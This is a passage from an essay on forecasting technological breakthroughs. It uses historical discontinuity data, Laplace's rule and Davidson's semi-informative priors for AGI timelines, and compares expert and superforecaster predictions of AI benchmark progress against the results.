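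*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) examined 38 trends and found that 20 had at least one sudden jump equal to more than ten years of progress at the earlier rate. In 15 of them, a jump exceeded a hundred years. Many of these jumps were doubtful because the earlier trend was unclear, but ten events had clearly produced more than a century of progress at once. The first telegraph cable across the Atlantic, in 1858, was 2,085 years ahead of the trend in message speed. Nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead of the trend in energy released per unit weight of explosive.

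These numbers are large partly because the earlier trends were slow. They also depend on how the researchers extended each trend. The steamship *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of the earlier trend if ships had been growing at a steady percentage rate, but only 11 or 13 years ahead if their growth had been accelerating along a particular curve.

The 38 trends were not a fair sample. AI Impacts (2019) collected around ninety suggestions of possible jumps, many of them from answers to questions on Facebook and Quora. It therefore treats its results as a loose upper limit on how common jumps are.

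*A prior for technological discontinuities*, by the forecasting researcher Nuño Sempere, estimates how often technologies make sudden jumps in progress. Sempere read about 50 technologies from Wikipedia's history of technology and judged that 19 had jumped and 13 might have. He called 12 of the jumps big, which is 24 percent of the 50 technologies. He guessed that only a third of the big ones would pass AI Impacts' stricter tests, so he put the share of technologies with a large, clear jump at roughly 10 percent.

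Sempere's judgements seem to have been generous, as he suspected. A researcher from AI Impacts commented that the group had studied eight of the same technologies, and had found big jumps in only three of the seven that Sempere had marked as plausible. That is close to the third he had guessed, so the comment doesn't weaken his 10 percent figure much.

Sempere also estimated that a technology that jumps at some point has about a 1 percent chance of doing so each year. He based this on 11 technologies that jumped after an average of 88 years, counting from 1750 or the technology's beginning, whichever was later. The average excludes technologies that haven't jumped yet. For a technology about which nothing else is known, he multiplied the two figures and got about 0.1 percent a year.

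A technology can disprove an impossibility claim without a jump in measured progress. The ratings of the best chess programs never jumped by more than ten years' progress between 1984 and 2018, yet a computer beat the world champion during that period, disproving any claim that no machine ever would. The Wrights' first flight refuted Newcomb, but it can't appear as a jump in AI Impacts' record of aircraft speeds because that record begins with the Wrights.

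The size of a jump is closer to a forecast error than to a gap between dismissal and arrival, because it measures how wrong someone would have been to extend the old trend. In 1933, someone extending the trend in explosives would have expected something as powerful as the atomic bomb in about 7,000 years. The bomb arrived in 1945, 12 years after Rutherford's speech.

### Laplace's rule and the first year's chance

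Researchers can study conjectures and trends in large numbers, but forecasters often want the yearly chance of solving a single open problem. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a rule for a similar case, in which someone knows nothing about the sun except that it has risen on each of *N* days. He assumed that every possible rate of sunrise, from never to always, was equally likely before the first observation. The chance of another sunrise is then (*N* + 1)/(*N* + 2). By the same rule, if people have tried and failed to do something for *m* years, the chance of success in the next year is 1/(*m* + 2).

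Davidson (2021) applied this rule to AGI in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for Open Philanthropy. He counted each year since the field's founding meeting at Dartmouth College in 1956 as one failed attempt, and found two serious faults in the rule. It gives a 50 percent chance of success in the first year of work and 91 percent in the first ten, which is too high for any ambitious research project. Its answer also depends on the length of an attempt, which is arbitrary. If each attempt lasts two years instead of one, the chance of success in the first ten years drops to 83 percent, and if each lasts a month, it rises to 99 percent.

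Davidson's remedy is to choose the first year's chance, *p*, from other evidence. In the simplest version of his model, the chance of success in the next year, after *m* failed years, is

1 / (1/p + m)

Laplace's rule is the case where p is 1/2. After 70 failed years, the number since 1956, it gives 1/72 for the next year. The chance of failing for another 20 years as well is

71/72 × 72/73 × … × 90/91 = 71/91

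because each numerator cancels the denominator before it. The chance of success within those 20 years is therefore 20/91, or about 22 percent. The same cancellation works for any p and any horizon of *h* years:

chance of success within h years = h / (1/p + m + h − 1)

If p is 1/300, the chance within 20 years is 20/389, or about 5 percent.

Seventy years without success cut Laplace's annual chance from 1/2 to 1/72, but cut the other only from 1/300 to 1/370. Someone who expected the work to take centuries learns little from those years. Davidson concludes that an estimate much below 5 percent for the years to 2036 must rest mainly on a belief that the problem looked extremely hard before anyone started.

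Davidson's full model has a setting that makes past failures lower the estimate more quickly or more slowly. The formula above uses his usual choice, which is at one end of the range he favours. At the other end, every failed year counts double.

*Measure is unceasing* (Sempere, 2023) set up a test of Laplace's rule on 206 open conjectures. The rule gave a 90 percent chance that mathematicians would settle between 6 and 16 of them in three years, and between 23 and 40 in ten. Bergal's rate of 1 in 170 implies only about 4 in three years and 12 in ten, so the ten-year count should clearly distinguish the two. The result may be hard to interpret, though, because language models now solve conjectures too. *Language models resolving OEIS conjectures* (Adamczewski, 2026) reports that a language model settled 147 of 492 open conjectures from an online encyclopedia of number sequences, though these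 were much more obscure than the ones in Sempere's test.

### Where the first year's chance comes from

Davidson chose p by asking what kind of problem AGI is. He tried four reference classes, each of which suggests a different value or limit for p. The last column shows the formula's result after 70 years without success.

| Reference class | Reasoning | p | Chance in the next 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
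| Goals of a serious scientific field, optimistic view | 50 percent chance of success in the first 50 years | 1/50 | 14% |
| Goals of a serious scientific field, cautious view | 25 percent chance in the first 100 years | 1/300 | 5% |
| Transformative technologies in development in 2020 | About ten exist, and on average fewer than 0.5 should arrive in a decade | below 1/100 | below 11% |
| Inventions that transformed work and society | Perhaps two in all of history | below 1/130 | below 9% |
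| Notable mathematical conjectures | AI Impacts' half-life | 1/170 | 8% |

Davidson considered the goals of scientific fields the most relevant class and conjectures the least, even though conjectures had the best data. His evidence on scientific fields was a list of 11 achievements that took a median of 75 years. The list includes only successes, so it has the same bias as the six reversals from Comte to Dolly, and his cautious estimate allows for this. His central value was 1/300, in a range from 1/1,000 to 1/100, and he said a reasonable person could differ from his numbers by a factor of three or more.

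The value of p follows from an estimate of how long such projects take, for example that a quarter of them succeed within a century. A commenter on *Grokking semi informative priors over AI timelines*, a visual guide to the model from the research group Epoch AI, called the whole approach useless, arguing that research has no clear-cut "first trial" and so nobody can give one a sensible probability. Research does work that way, but the formula doesn't require literal trials.

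The model also implies that the first year of research is the most likely to succeed, which is harder to defend. Davidson therefore tried versions in which AGI needs several separate achievements, like the "miracles" that Myhrvold was counting. In these versions, the annual chance of success starts near zero, climbs for some decades and then slowly declines. When he kept the chance of success in the first century the same, requiring two achievements instead of one raised the chance of AGI by 2036 from 4.2 to 5.4 percent, and requiring a hundred raised it to 6.9 percent. The chance rises because the model takes probability away from the early years, which have already passed, and because it includes no information about how many achievements are still missing.

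Davidson deliberately limited the evidence he used. He wanted to know what someone should believe about AGI's arrival if all they heard, once a year, was that it had not arrived and how much effort had gone into it. His figures are a starting point, and anyone who has looked at actual AI systems should adjust them.

### Counting effort instead of years

Calendar years are a poor measure of the effort spent on a problem. Szilard was almost alone in looking for a chain reaction until 1938, but teams in several countries worked on it from 1939. A formula that counts each year as one equal attempt gives the early failures too much weight and so underestimates the chance of later success.

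The starting date raises the same problem. A sceptic could start counting in 5000 BC, because people have wanted machines to do their work for thousands of years. Davidson found that this lowers the chance of AGI by 2036 to about 0.2 percent, whether p is 1/50 or 1/1,000. But few people were alive in ancient times, and hardly any were inventors. When he weighted each year by world population, the seven thousand years before 1956 counted as only 168 modern years. With p at 1/300, the chance by 2036 was then 2.9 percent, not far below the 4.2 percent from a 1956 start.

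Davidson also counted attempts by research effort instead of by year, with one attempt for each 1 percent growth in the total years researchers had spent on AI. He used percentages because ideas tend to get harder to find, so a field needs more and more work to make the same progress. If the total grows by 4.3 percent a year, roughly the historical rate for American research as a whole, each year counts as about four attempts. He thought AI research was growing by about 11 percent a year, which makes each year count as between ten and eleven.

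More attempts per year make future success more likely, but they also mean that researchers have already failed more often. On balance, this raised his central estimate for 2036 from 4 to 8 percent. When he measured attempts by the computing power used to train the largest AI system, the estimate rose to 15 percent. His overall figures, which combine the three measures and include a 10 percent initial weight on AGI being impossible, were 8 percent by 2036 and 20 percent by 2100.

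Effort seems the better measure where a shortage of researchers limits progress, as it usually does in mathematics. Even there, the amount of effort can change quickly. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that many of the people who joined Thomas Bloom's website for Paul Erdős's unsolved problems in autumn 2025 were not professional mathematicians. Effort is a worse measure where everyone is waiting for the same missing part, as in 1903, when one good petrol engine would have helped more than another thousand people building gliders.

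### Can anyone predict a discovery?

The philosopher Karl Popper argued in *The Poverty of Historicism*, published as a book in 1957, that the growth of knowledge is unpredictable in principle. If knowledge really grows, nobody can know today what people will discover only tomorrow. Because knowledge shapes history, he concluded, nobody can predict the course of history scientifically either.

Alasdair MacIntyre, in *After Virtue* (1981), illustrated the point with a conversation in the Stone Age. Someone predicts that a person will invent the wheel within ten years. A listener asks what a wheel is. To answer, the predictor has to describe a rim, spokes and an axle, and so invents the wheel, which means nobody can invent it in the next ten years. Similarly, to predict on 11 September 1933 that Szilard was about to think of a neutron chain reaction, someone would have had to think of one first.

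The argument is sound, but it applies only to the content of an idea. Forecasters can predict the rate at which ideas arrive without knowing any of them, just as an insurer can predict how many houses will burn down next year without knowing which. Sempere didn't need any of the proofs to forecast that mathematicians would settle 6 to 16 conjectures in three years. People can also describe what an invention will do without knowing how it will work. The Stone Age prophet could safely have predicted "a way to move heavy loads with less effort", and Newcomb understood what a flying machine was.

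Popper's argument limits how far ahead forecasters can trust a past rate. Some discoveries change the speed of later ones, as computers did, and a forecaster would have to anticipate the discovery to predict that change in detail. Anyone who forecasts from a past rate is therefore assuming that no such change will happen.

The rate would also mean very little if each discovery depended on one irreplaceable genius. *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), by the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas, gives strong evidence that discoveries don't depend on one person. It lists 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people made independently, often within a few years of each other. Newton and Leibniz both invented calculus, Scheele and Priestley both discovered oxygen, and Darwin and Wallace both arrived at natural selection. Ogburn and Thomas argued that once a culture has the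 necessary parts, somebody will put them together. The physics of 1939 fits this argument well, since Frisch and Anderson each detected the energy released by fission and two groups found the neutrons it emits.

However, their list contains only multiple discoveries, so it can't show what share of all discoveries they make up. Nor does it prove that a discovery is inevitable once the parts exist. Suppose that, in some period, each idea that is ready for discovery occurs to one person on average, independently of who else has it. Then by chance:

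- 37 percent of the ideas occur to nobody
- 37 percent occur to exactly one person
- 26 percent occur to two or more people

In this example, more than a quarter of the ideas have several discoverers, and yet people miss over a third of them entirely.

Simultaneous discovery suggests that the yearly chance of solving a real open problem is seldom constant. It stays near zero while an essential part is missing and rises steeply when that part appears. Nobody could have designed a neutron chain reaction before Chadwick discovered the neutron in 1932, and Szilard thought of one the next year. An average rate will therefore be too high for most of the time a problem is unsolved and much too low near the end. Experts can easily miss the change because the missing part may come from another field.

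### Hours, decades or centuries

The table shows the gap length that each rate would imply. The two AGI rows are based on 70 failed years, counting each calendar year as one attempt.

| Source of the rate | Within a day | Within 10 years | Within 100 years | More than 200 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conjectures (Hisano and Sornette) | 1 in 37,000 | 10% | 63% | 14% |
| Conjectures (Bergal) | 1 in 62,000 | 6% | 45% | 31% |
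| AGI, Laplace's rule | 1 in 26,000 | 12% | 58% | 26% |
| AGI, Davidson's model with p = 1/300 | 1 in 135,000 | 3% | 21% | 65% |

A gap of hours should be extremely rare at any of these rates. At Bergal's rate, we would expect about one in 62,000 impossibility statements to be proved wrong the next day by chance. Chance probably doesn't explain the short gap after Rutherford's statement, since his speech prompted Szilard's idea.

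Gaps of a few decades are common but not typical. The median of 17 years for the six famous reversals would require a hazard rate of about 4 percent a year, at least four times the rate for conjectures. The topics that many Japanese experts thought would never come true give a more believable figure. If their hazard rate was constant, the share that had come at least partly true by 1996 implies a rate of about 0.8 percent a year for the 1971 topics and 0.5 percent for the 1976 ones. These rates are close to those for conjectures, but the similarity may be partly luck, because the numbers are small and the scoring was lenient.

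Brooks's forecast of "most likely, centuries" looks reasonable by this standard. When he wrote in 2014, AI research was 58 years old. With p at 1/300, Davidson's formula gives a 64 percent chance that AGI was then more than 200 years away. It also gives a 5 percent chance that AGI would arrive within 20 years, before allowing for growth in researchers and computing power. That is far more than the infinitesimal risk that Russell thought people could ignore.

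## Forecasts of AI progress checked against results

Forecasters have made hundreds of smaller predictions about AI that came due within a few years, unlike Brooks's "centuries", which nobody will be able to check for a long time. Many of them name a number, a date and a public test, such as the best score on a set of mathematics problems by 30 June 2022. This leaves scorers much less to argue about than they had with Kahn and Wiener's list or Japan's surveys. The forecasters often gave probabilities too, so we can tell a confident mistake from a reasonable doubt. The main weakness of this evidence is that it covers one technology during a few years of very fast progress.

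### Ninety-five predictions of human-level AI

The 95 predictions that Brooks cited in 2014 come from *How We're Predicting AI* (2012), by Armstrong and Sotala. They belong to a set of 257 predictions about AI, most of which gave no date. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year, using the midpoint when a forecaster gave a range. He and Sotala classed 62 as expert and 33 as non-expert. Human-level AI was 16 to 25 years away according to 34 percent of the expert predictions and 39 percent of the non-expert ones. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that the two groups were indistinguishable.

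This comparison rested on a spreadsheet error. Grace (2016) noticed in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that the published data had no column for expertise. The column Armstrong and Sotala used recorded how each forecaster reached a date, and one possible entry was "expert authority". That entry seems to have covered experts who gave no reasons, but also non-experts who relied on what experts said. Several people appeared in both groups, including Ray Kurzweil and Brooks. Sotala (2016) acknowledged the mistake in a post of the same title.

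Armstrong then divided the predictions by the forecaster's occupation:

| Group | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on human-level AI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

He warned that the data were very sparse, but the cluster of predictions at about two decades comes mostly from futurists and from people who had chosen to work on human-level AI, perhaps because they thought it was near. Brooks was right that predictions cluster there, but this study no longer supports his claim that experts did no better than laymen. It doesn't show that experts did better either, because human-level AI hasn't arrived and nobody can check most of the predicted dates yet.

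Armstrong and Sotala also found that 15 predictions that had already failed were spread out much like the rest in how many years away they put AI. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a prediction could fail by 2012 only if its date had passed. A 1970 prediction that AI would take 60 years, for example, could not be among the 15.

People who publish a date may also be more optimistic than their colleagues. Most of the computer scientists Donald Michie surveyed in the early 1970s apparently did not expect human-level AI by 2014, and they were right. He surveyed about ten times as many people as had published the known predictions from before 1980, yet the database seems to count his survey as a single prediction. AI Impacts makes a similar distinction between individuals and groups. The predicted dates differ by a century or so, so many forecasters must be wrong, but the forecasts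 as a whole could still be informative.

### Go before 2016

Forecasts about the board game Go are easier to check, because a match settles the question. A player has about 250 legal moves at each turn, compared with about 35 in chess. Looking four moves ahead means considering about 3.9 billion sequences in Go and 1.5 million in chess, so the kind of search Deep Blue used to beat Kasparov at chess seemed hopeless for Go. In July 1997, two months after that match, the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the New York Times that it might take a hundred years or more for a computer to beat humans at Go. AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, in March 2016. That was less than 19 years after Hut's forecast, and more than 80 years earlier than he had suggested.

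Hut is often quoted, but he was an astrophysicist and did not write Go programs. Feng-hsiung Hsu, who had designed Deep Blue's chips, made a much better forecast. He wrote in 2007 that a machine could reach champion level within ten years. He was right about the date but wrong to expect that brute force would be enough. AlphaGo used neural networks to pick out the few moves worth searching.

In 2014 Rémi Coulom, who wrote one of the best Go programs, reluctantly guessed that it would take another ten years for a program to beat a top professional. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* gave about the same estimate that year, based on how fast Go programs had recently been improving. AlphaGo did it in less than two years. Both forecasts were reasonable given the steady trend, but a new method led to faster progress.

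### The MATH contest

In August 2021 the Berkeley computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt and his research group started a contest to predict AI scores on four benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems. Paid forecasters entered through the platform Hypermind, and each question carried a $5,000 prize. One benchmark, MATH, consists of problems from mathematics competitions, and the best system at the time solved 6.9 percent of them. The forecasters expected 12.7 percent by 30 June 2022, but the result was 50.3 percent, as Steinhardt (2022) reported in *AI forecasting one year in*.

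The forecasters had not expected MATH scores to pass 50 percent until 2025, and even that prediction had struck Steinhardt as surprisingly bold. The result came about three years early. Google happened to publish it on the day the forecasts fell due, so the forecasters would have looked far better if it had been published a day later.

The forecasters also underestimated progress on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. They predicted a score of 57 percent, and the best system scored 68. Their forecast for recognising actions in video was slightly too low. Their forecast was too high for the fourth benchmark, which tests whether a system can recognise pictures altered to fool it.

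Hypermind's software may have made the forecasting errors worse, because it limited how wide a range forecasters could give. Eli Lifland, one of the contestants, thought he would very probably have missed the MATH result even without that limit. Steinhardt had also paid a respected team called Samotsvety about $2,500 to forecast the MATH score in 2026. The score of 50.3 percent was at about the 75th percentile of that forecast, so Samotsvety gave only about a one-in-four chance of a higher score in 2026.

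When Steinhardt's group released MATH, at least one person told them the benchmark was pointless because it was so far beyond what AI could do. The remark was private and the speaker is anonymous, so it doesn't qualify as an impossibility statement, but it probably reflects what many researchers thought. Steinhardt suspected that the median researcher would have done even worse than the forecasters.

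He changed his mind about experts a year later. He had published his own forecasts for MATH and MMLU in July 2022, and both results fell well within his range. The best MATH score by June 2023 was 69.6 percent, slightly below his median. In *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), he judged that AI experts in another tournament were also doing better than its superforecasters, who are generalists with a strong record of predicting world events.

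Steinhardt thought effort partly explained the difference. The bad expert forecasts he remembered were opinions from hallway conversations, while the good ones were numbers that people had worked out for a small reward. Claims that a technology is impossible are usually more like the hallway opinions. Rutherford, for example, made his in a speech, without being asked for a probability.

One contestant declined to forecast MMLU scores because he knew the score of OpenAI's GPT-4 many months before the public did. A forecaster without that knowledge could have predicted that the score was years away when GPT-4 had already reached it.

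### The tournament of 2022

The other tournament, run by the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), brought together 169 experts and superforecasters in 2022 to discuss threats to humanity. By 2025, 38 of its 172 questions had known answers. The table gives the average probability that each group had assigned to what actually happened on four AI questions, from FRI's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

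| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

An event with a 2.3 percent chance happens about once in 43 tries, so the Olympiad result alone doesn't prove that the superforecasters reasoned badly. All four outcomes depended on the same rapid improvement in language models, so they are closer to one surprise than to four. If they had been independent, the chance of all four happening would have been about 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters' figures and 1 in 500 by the experts'.

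The same forecasters were far too optimistic about climate technology. In 2024, machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 10,000 tonnes, while the median superforecaster had predicted 320,000 and the median expert 600,000. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, compared with forecasts of $4.50 and $3.50 respectively. Their errors on AI were therefore not part of a general habit of underestimating technology.

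Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Neither group was more accurate than two simple rules, assuming no change and assuming that recent trends would continue. Both rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events or things that change slowly.

Forecasters have also made errors in both directions about AI. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) scored forecasts that Open Philanthropy had commissioned in 2019 from Metaculus, a website where anyone can submit predictions. By June 2023, 69 of the 111 questions had clear answers. Forecasters had underestimated benchmark scores but overestimated how much computing power researchers would use and how many papers they would publish. Someone who knew only those two inputs would have had little reason to expect scores to exceed the forecasts.

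### Experts in late 2025

FRI also runs a regular survey of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters. Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, FRI asked them about the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, which uses problems from programming contests. The median expert predicted a best score of 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. According to FRI's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 percent soon after the survey closed, five years earlier than the median expert had predicted.

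One reader pointed out that the test had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. Four other models had already solved one problem each, three different problems in all, which means GPT-5.2 added only two to the total that AI systems had solved.

Luck might explain part of the record score. If a model has a 14 percent chance of solving each problem, independently of the others, it has about a 5 percent chance of solving five or more out of 15. But the record is the best score among many models. If ten equally good models each tried a different set of 15 problems, the chance that at least one would solve five or more is about 39 percent. This is only a rough guide, because the real models were not equally good and did not try separate sets. The experts probably did underestimate progress, but one score on 15 problems can't show by how much.

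Experts' forecasts were closer in spring 2026, though again too cautious. FRI asked about the *time horizon* used by the research group METR, which is the length of software task, in hours of work for a human expert, that an AI system completes at a given success rate. At 80 percent success, the record was 1.5 hours when the survey began on 20 April. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Claude Mythos, according to FRI's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

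### FrontierMath, from 2 percent to 98

AI systems have reached a nearly perfect score on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, despite experts' early doubts. The research group Epoch AI released the problems in November 2024. Most were unpublished, and a computer could check the answers. Existing models solved about 2 percent. Terence Tao, who won the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, had seen some of the hardest problems and thought they would "resist AIs for several years at least". Timothy Gowers, another medallist, thought that getting even one such problem right was well beyond the AI systems of the time.

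Gowers described what existing systems could do, while Tao predicted the minimum time that progress would take. Epoch AI added an even harder set of problems, Tier 4, in July 2025.

| Date | Problems | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Original set | 2% |
| December 2024 | Original set | 24%, OpenAI's o3 |
| End of 2025 | Original set | 40.7% |
| July 2025 | Tier 4 | About 5% |
| Late 2025 | Tier 4 | 19%, Gemini 3 Pro |
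| Early 2026 | Tier 4 | 31%, GPT-5.2 Pro |
| September 2026 | Tier 4, corrected | 97.6%, GPT-6 Astra |

About six weeks after Tao's statement, OpenAI claimed that o3 had solved a quarter of the problems, though Epoch AI measured only about 10 percent for the version released the following April. If the gap ends instead when a system could solve nearly all the problems, it is about 22 months. In September 2026 the technology outlet QbitAI reported that GPT-6 Astra had solved the last Tier 4 problem that no AI had solved, and that Epoch AI had declared the tier saturated, meaning too easy to distinguish the best models. Even 22 months is shorter than Tao's "several years at least", although he may have been thinking of only the hardest problems in the original set, many of which a system scoring 24 percent would leave unsolved.

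OpenAI had paid for much of FrontierMath and could see many of the problems, so it might have trained its models on them. Epoch AI therefore withheld the solutions to 20 of the 48 Tier 4 problems in use in early 2026. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5.2 Pro solved 10 of those 20 but only 5 of the 28 that OpenAI had, the opposite of what training on the problems would produce. The model also solved a problem by the topologist Joel Hass, then a harder version that he suggested afterward. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solves math problems that stumped every AI model before it* reports that mathematicians mostly praised the solutions, though some found them imprecise.

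The first and last Tier 4 scores are hard to compare exactly because the problem set changed. In June 2026 Epoch AI corrected the benchmark after finding errors in 42 percent of all FrontierMath problems, which left 43 problems in Tier 4. If 42 percent of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible to get right, a score of 5 percent would mean that the model had solved about 9 percent of the sound ones (5/0.58). The corrections can therefore explain only a small part of the rise to 97.6 percent.

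### Forecasters who were nearly right

People who followed AI closely predicted the original FrontierMath scores very well. In a survey around the start of 2025, the median of 421 respondents was 40 percent for the end of the year, and the result was 40.7. They had an advantage over Tao, since many of them answered after OpenAI had announced o3's score. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their forecasts with the results on five benchmarks:

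| Benchmark | Starting score | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks, where 1 is a human expert's score) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (security competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing faults in software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |

The starting scores predate o3, which raised SWE-bench Verified to 71.7 percent and FrontierMath to 24 percent.

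The one forecast that was too high may have failed because the benchmark was flawed. In February 2026 OpenAI audited 138 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified and found that at least 59.4 percent of them, about 82 problems, had tests that rejected correct solutions. Those problems make up about 16 percent of the whole set, so a program that solved every problem correctly, without having seen the expected answers, might have scored no more than about 84 percent.

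The survey's organisers recruited respondents mainly through social media and an AI newsletter, and half of the respondents expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, so they were not typical experts. Their forecasts were close on most benchmarks and far too low on revenue, even though people with that view might be expected to overestimate progress everywhere. They predicted that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would have a combined revenue of $16 billion a year by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. They overestimated public concern, expecting 2 percent of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, when about 0.6 percent did.

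### Late promises and small effects

Company leaders have often been too optimistic, most clearly about driverless cars. In October 2016 Elon Musk said that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017, and in April 2019 he promised more than a million driverless taxis by the following year. Tesla missed both deadlines. The promises that Brooks collected in 2017 also went unmet.

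A car must handle nearly every situation correctly before anyone can remove the driver, whereas a program set a record on the MATH benchmark by solving half the problems. According to METR, Claude Mythos completed tasks of at least 16 hours about half the time, but the limit fell to about three hours when it had to succeed 80 percent of the time. Even an 80 percent success rate would be far too low for a car crossing a junction. A forecaster could therefore predict a benchmark score correctly and still be years too early about a product that needs the same skill.

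AI company leaders have done better on recent progress in language models. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checked forecasts against 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, and AI experts somewhat less. For the most part, only company leaders had been too optimistic. Todd estimated that what they expected in six months took six to 18 months. He said he had underestimated progress too.

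The best-known fast forecast of recent years was also too fast. In spring 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems surpass people at a wide range of mental work in 2027. In February 2026 the project estimated that progress had reached about two-thirds of the pace it expected. Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) reports that the project moved its likely dates to between 2029 and 2032. Progress was still faster than most experts had forecast, so the project may have overestimated the pace while most experts underestimated it.

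Metaculus forecasters also moved their date for "weakly general AI" later between 2025 and 2026, and in July 2026 it stood at August 2028. The question requires a single system to pass four tests: a text conversation in which it passes for human, a set of ambiguous sentences, a school mathematics exam, and the old video game Montezuma's Revenge, which it must learn from limited play. The conversation test follows a contest that no longer runs. The date could therefore slip because nobody has bothered to put one system through all four tests, even if a company could already build one that would pass. Brooks made a similar point about skills that lack "application demand".

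Controlled experiments have sometimes found that AI helped less than people expected. In 2025, METR asked 16 experienced programmers to complete 246 tasks on software they knew well, and randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent, and outside experts in economics and machine learning predicted nearly 40 percent. Instead, the tasks took 19 percent longer with AI. Afterwards, the programmers still thought AI had cut their time by about 20 percent.

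This experiment tested tools from early 2025, and METR's later work suggested that newer ones did save time. But some programmers refused to take part in the later work if it meant doing tasks without AI, and others held back the tasks where they expected AI to help most. This selection makes the later estimate unreliable. If the programmers who gain most from AI stay away, the experiment will understate its benefits.

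Results from biology also depend on what people measure. Respondents to the 2025 survey gave only a 30 percent chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats from "medium" to "high" during the year. OpenAI did raise it, but as a precaution, without proof that novices could use the models to make a weapon. In a randomised trial with about 150 novices that summer, those who could use language models were no more likely to complete a series of laboratory procedures than those who had only the internet. The forecasters may therefore have been right about how much the models could help a beginner in a laboratory, even though they were wrong about the rating.

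### Benchmarks that are about to move

Researchers usually build a benchmark just beyond what current systems can do, because a test is little use for comparing models if the best one already scores 90 percent or if none will score above zero for years. When *LiveCodeBench Pro* was released, the best model solved 53 percent of its medium problems and none of its hard ones, so even the hard section belonged to a test that models could already partly do.

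The effect on the gap can be large. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system's score on a test follows the S-shaped curve

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−2t))

where *t* is the number of years since the score was 50 percent. It takes about 2.9 years to rise from 5 to 95 percent. However, it takes another 3.1 years before that to rise from 0.01 to 5 percent, and for more than two of those years the score is below 1 percent. On a set of 50 problems, that would usually look like zero. Someone who doubted at the earlier point that machines would ever master the test would have to wait six years to be proved wrong. Someone who voiced the same doubt when researchers released the benchmark, with the score at 5 percent, would have to wait only three.

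Short gaps on benchmarks are therefore partly a result of how the benchmarks are designed, so we can't use them to estimate how long experts' doubts about other technologies will last. Companies also shorten the gaps by improving their models on well-known tests. Respondents to the 2025 survey made this point about SWE-bench Verified, which some engineers work on full time.

However, this doesn't explain why forecasters underestimated the scores. Steinhardt's contestants knew that MATH stood at 6.9 percent, and they could have looked up how quickly scores on earlier benchmarks had risen. One commenter cited LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, where the best score rose from 7.3 to 49 percent within a year. A forecast recorded in advance is still a fair test when the benchmark's scores were likely to rise, because the forecaster could have allowed for that.

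A benchmark score is also far from the volitional intelligence Brooks had in mind, because solving a Tier 4 problem doesn't require purposes, hands or any insight into people. Tao's error and the experts' low forecasts for programming are a reason to doubt similar confidence about any skill a written test can measure, but they can't refute Brooks's "centuries".

Whether a forecast has come true can also depend on the test used. In 2025 the statistician Nate Silver predicted that AI would need 10 to 15 years to match top human forecasters, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected it to take one or two, according to FRI's *How well can large language models predict the future?* By July 2026, FRI's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the best systems were probably equal to superforecasters on FRI's own benchmark. Another forecaster had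 written that language models could not compete with the best humans on political and social questions. A year later he thought they were close, according to Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026).

By that measure Cowen was right and Silver was off by at least nine years. But Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* (2026) found that a team of ten professional forecasters still beat the leading programs across 99 questions about events between January and May. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* says that programs were at least as good as superforecasters on ordinary questions, but probably still behind them on conditional ones, such as how an election result would affect the stock market. If Silver meant every kind of question, programs have not yet reached the level he was describing.

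### The spread of AGI dates

Current forecasts for human-level AI differ by more than twenty years, partly because forecasters mean different things by it.

| Forecaster | Event | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, spring 2026 | A leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than its AI programmers | Mid-2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | One system passes the four tests of "weakly general AI" | August 2028 |
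| Survey of 421 people, around the start of 2025 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2030 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | The first "general AI system", with a harder set of tests | October 2032 |
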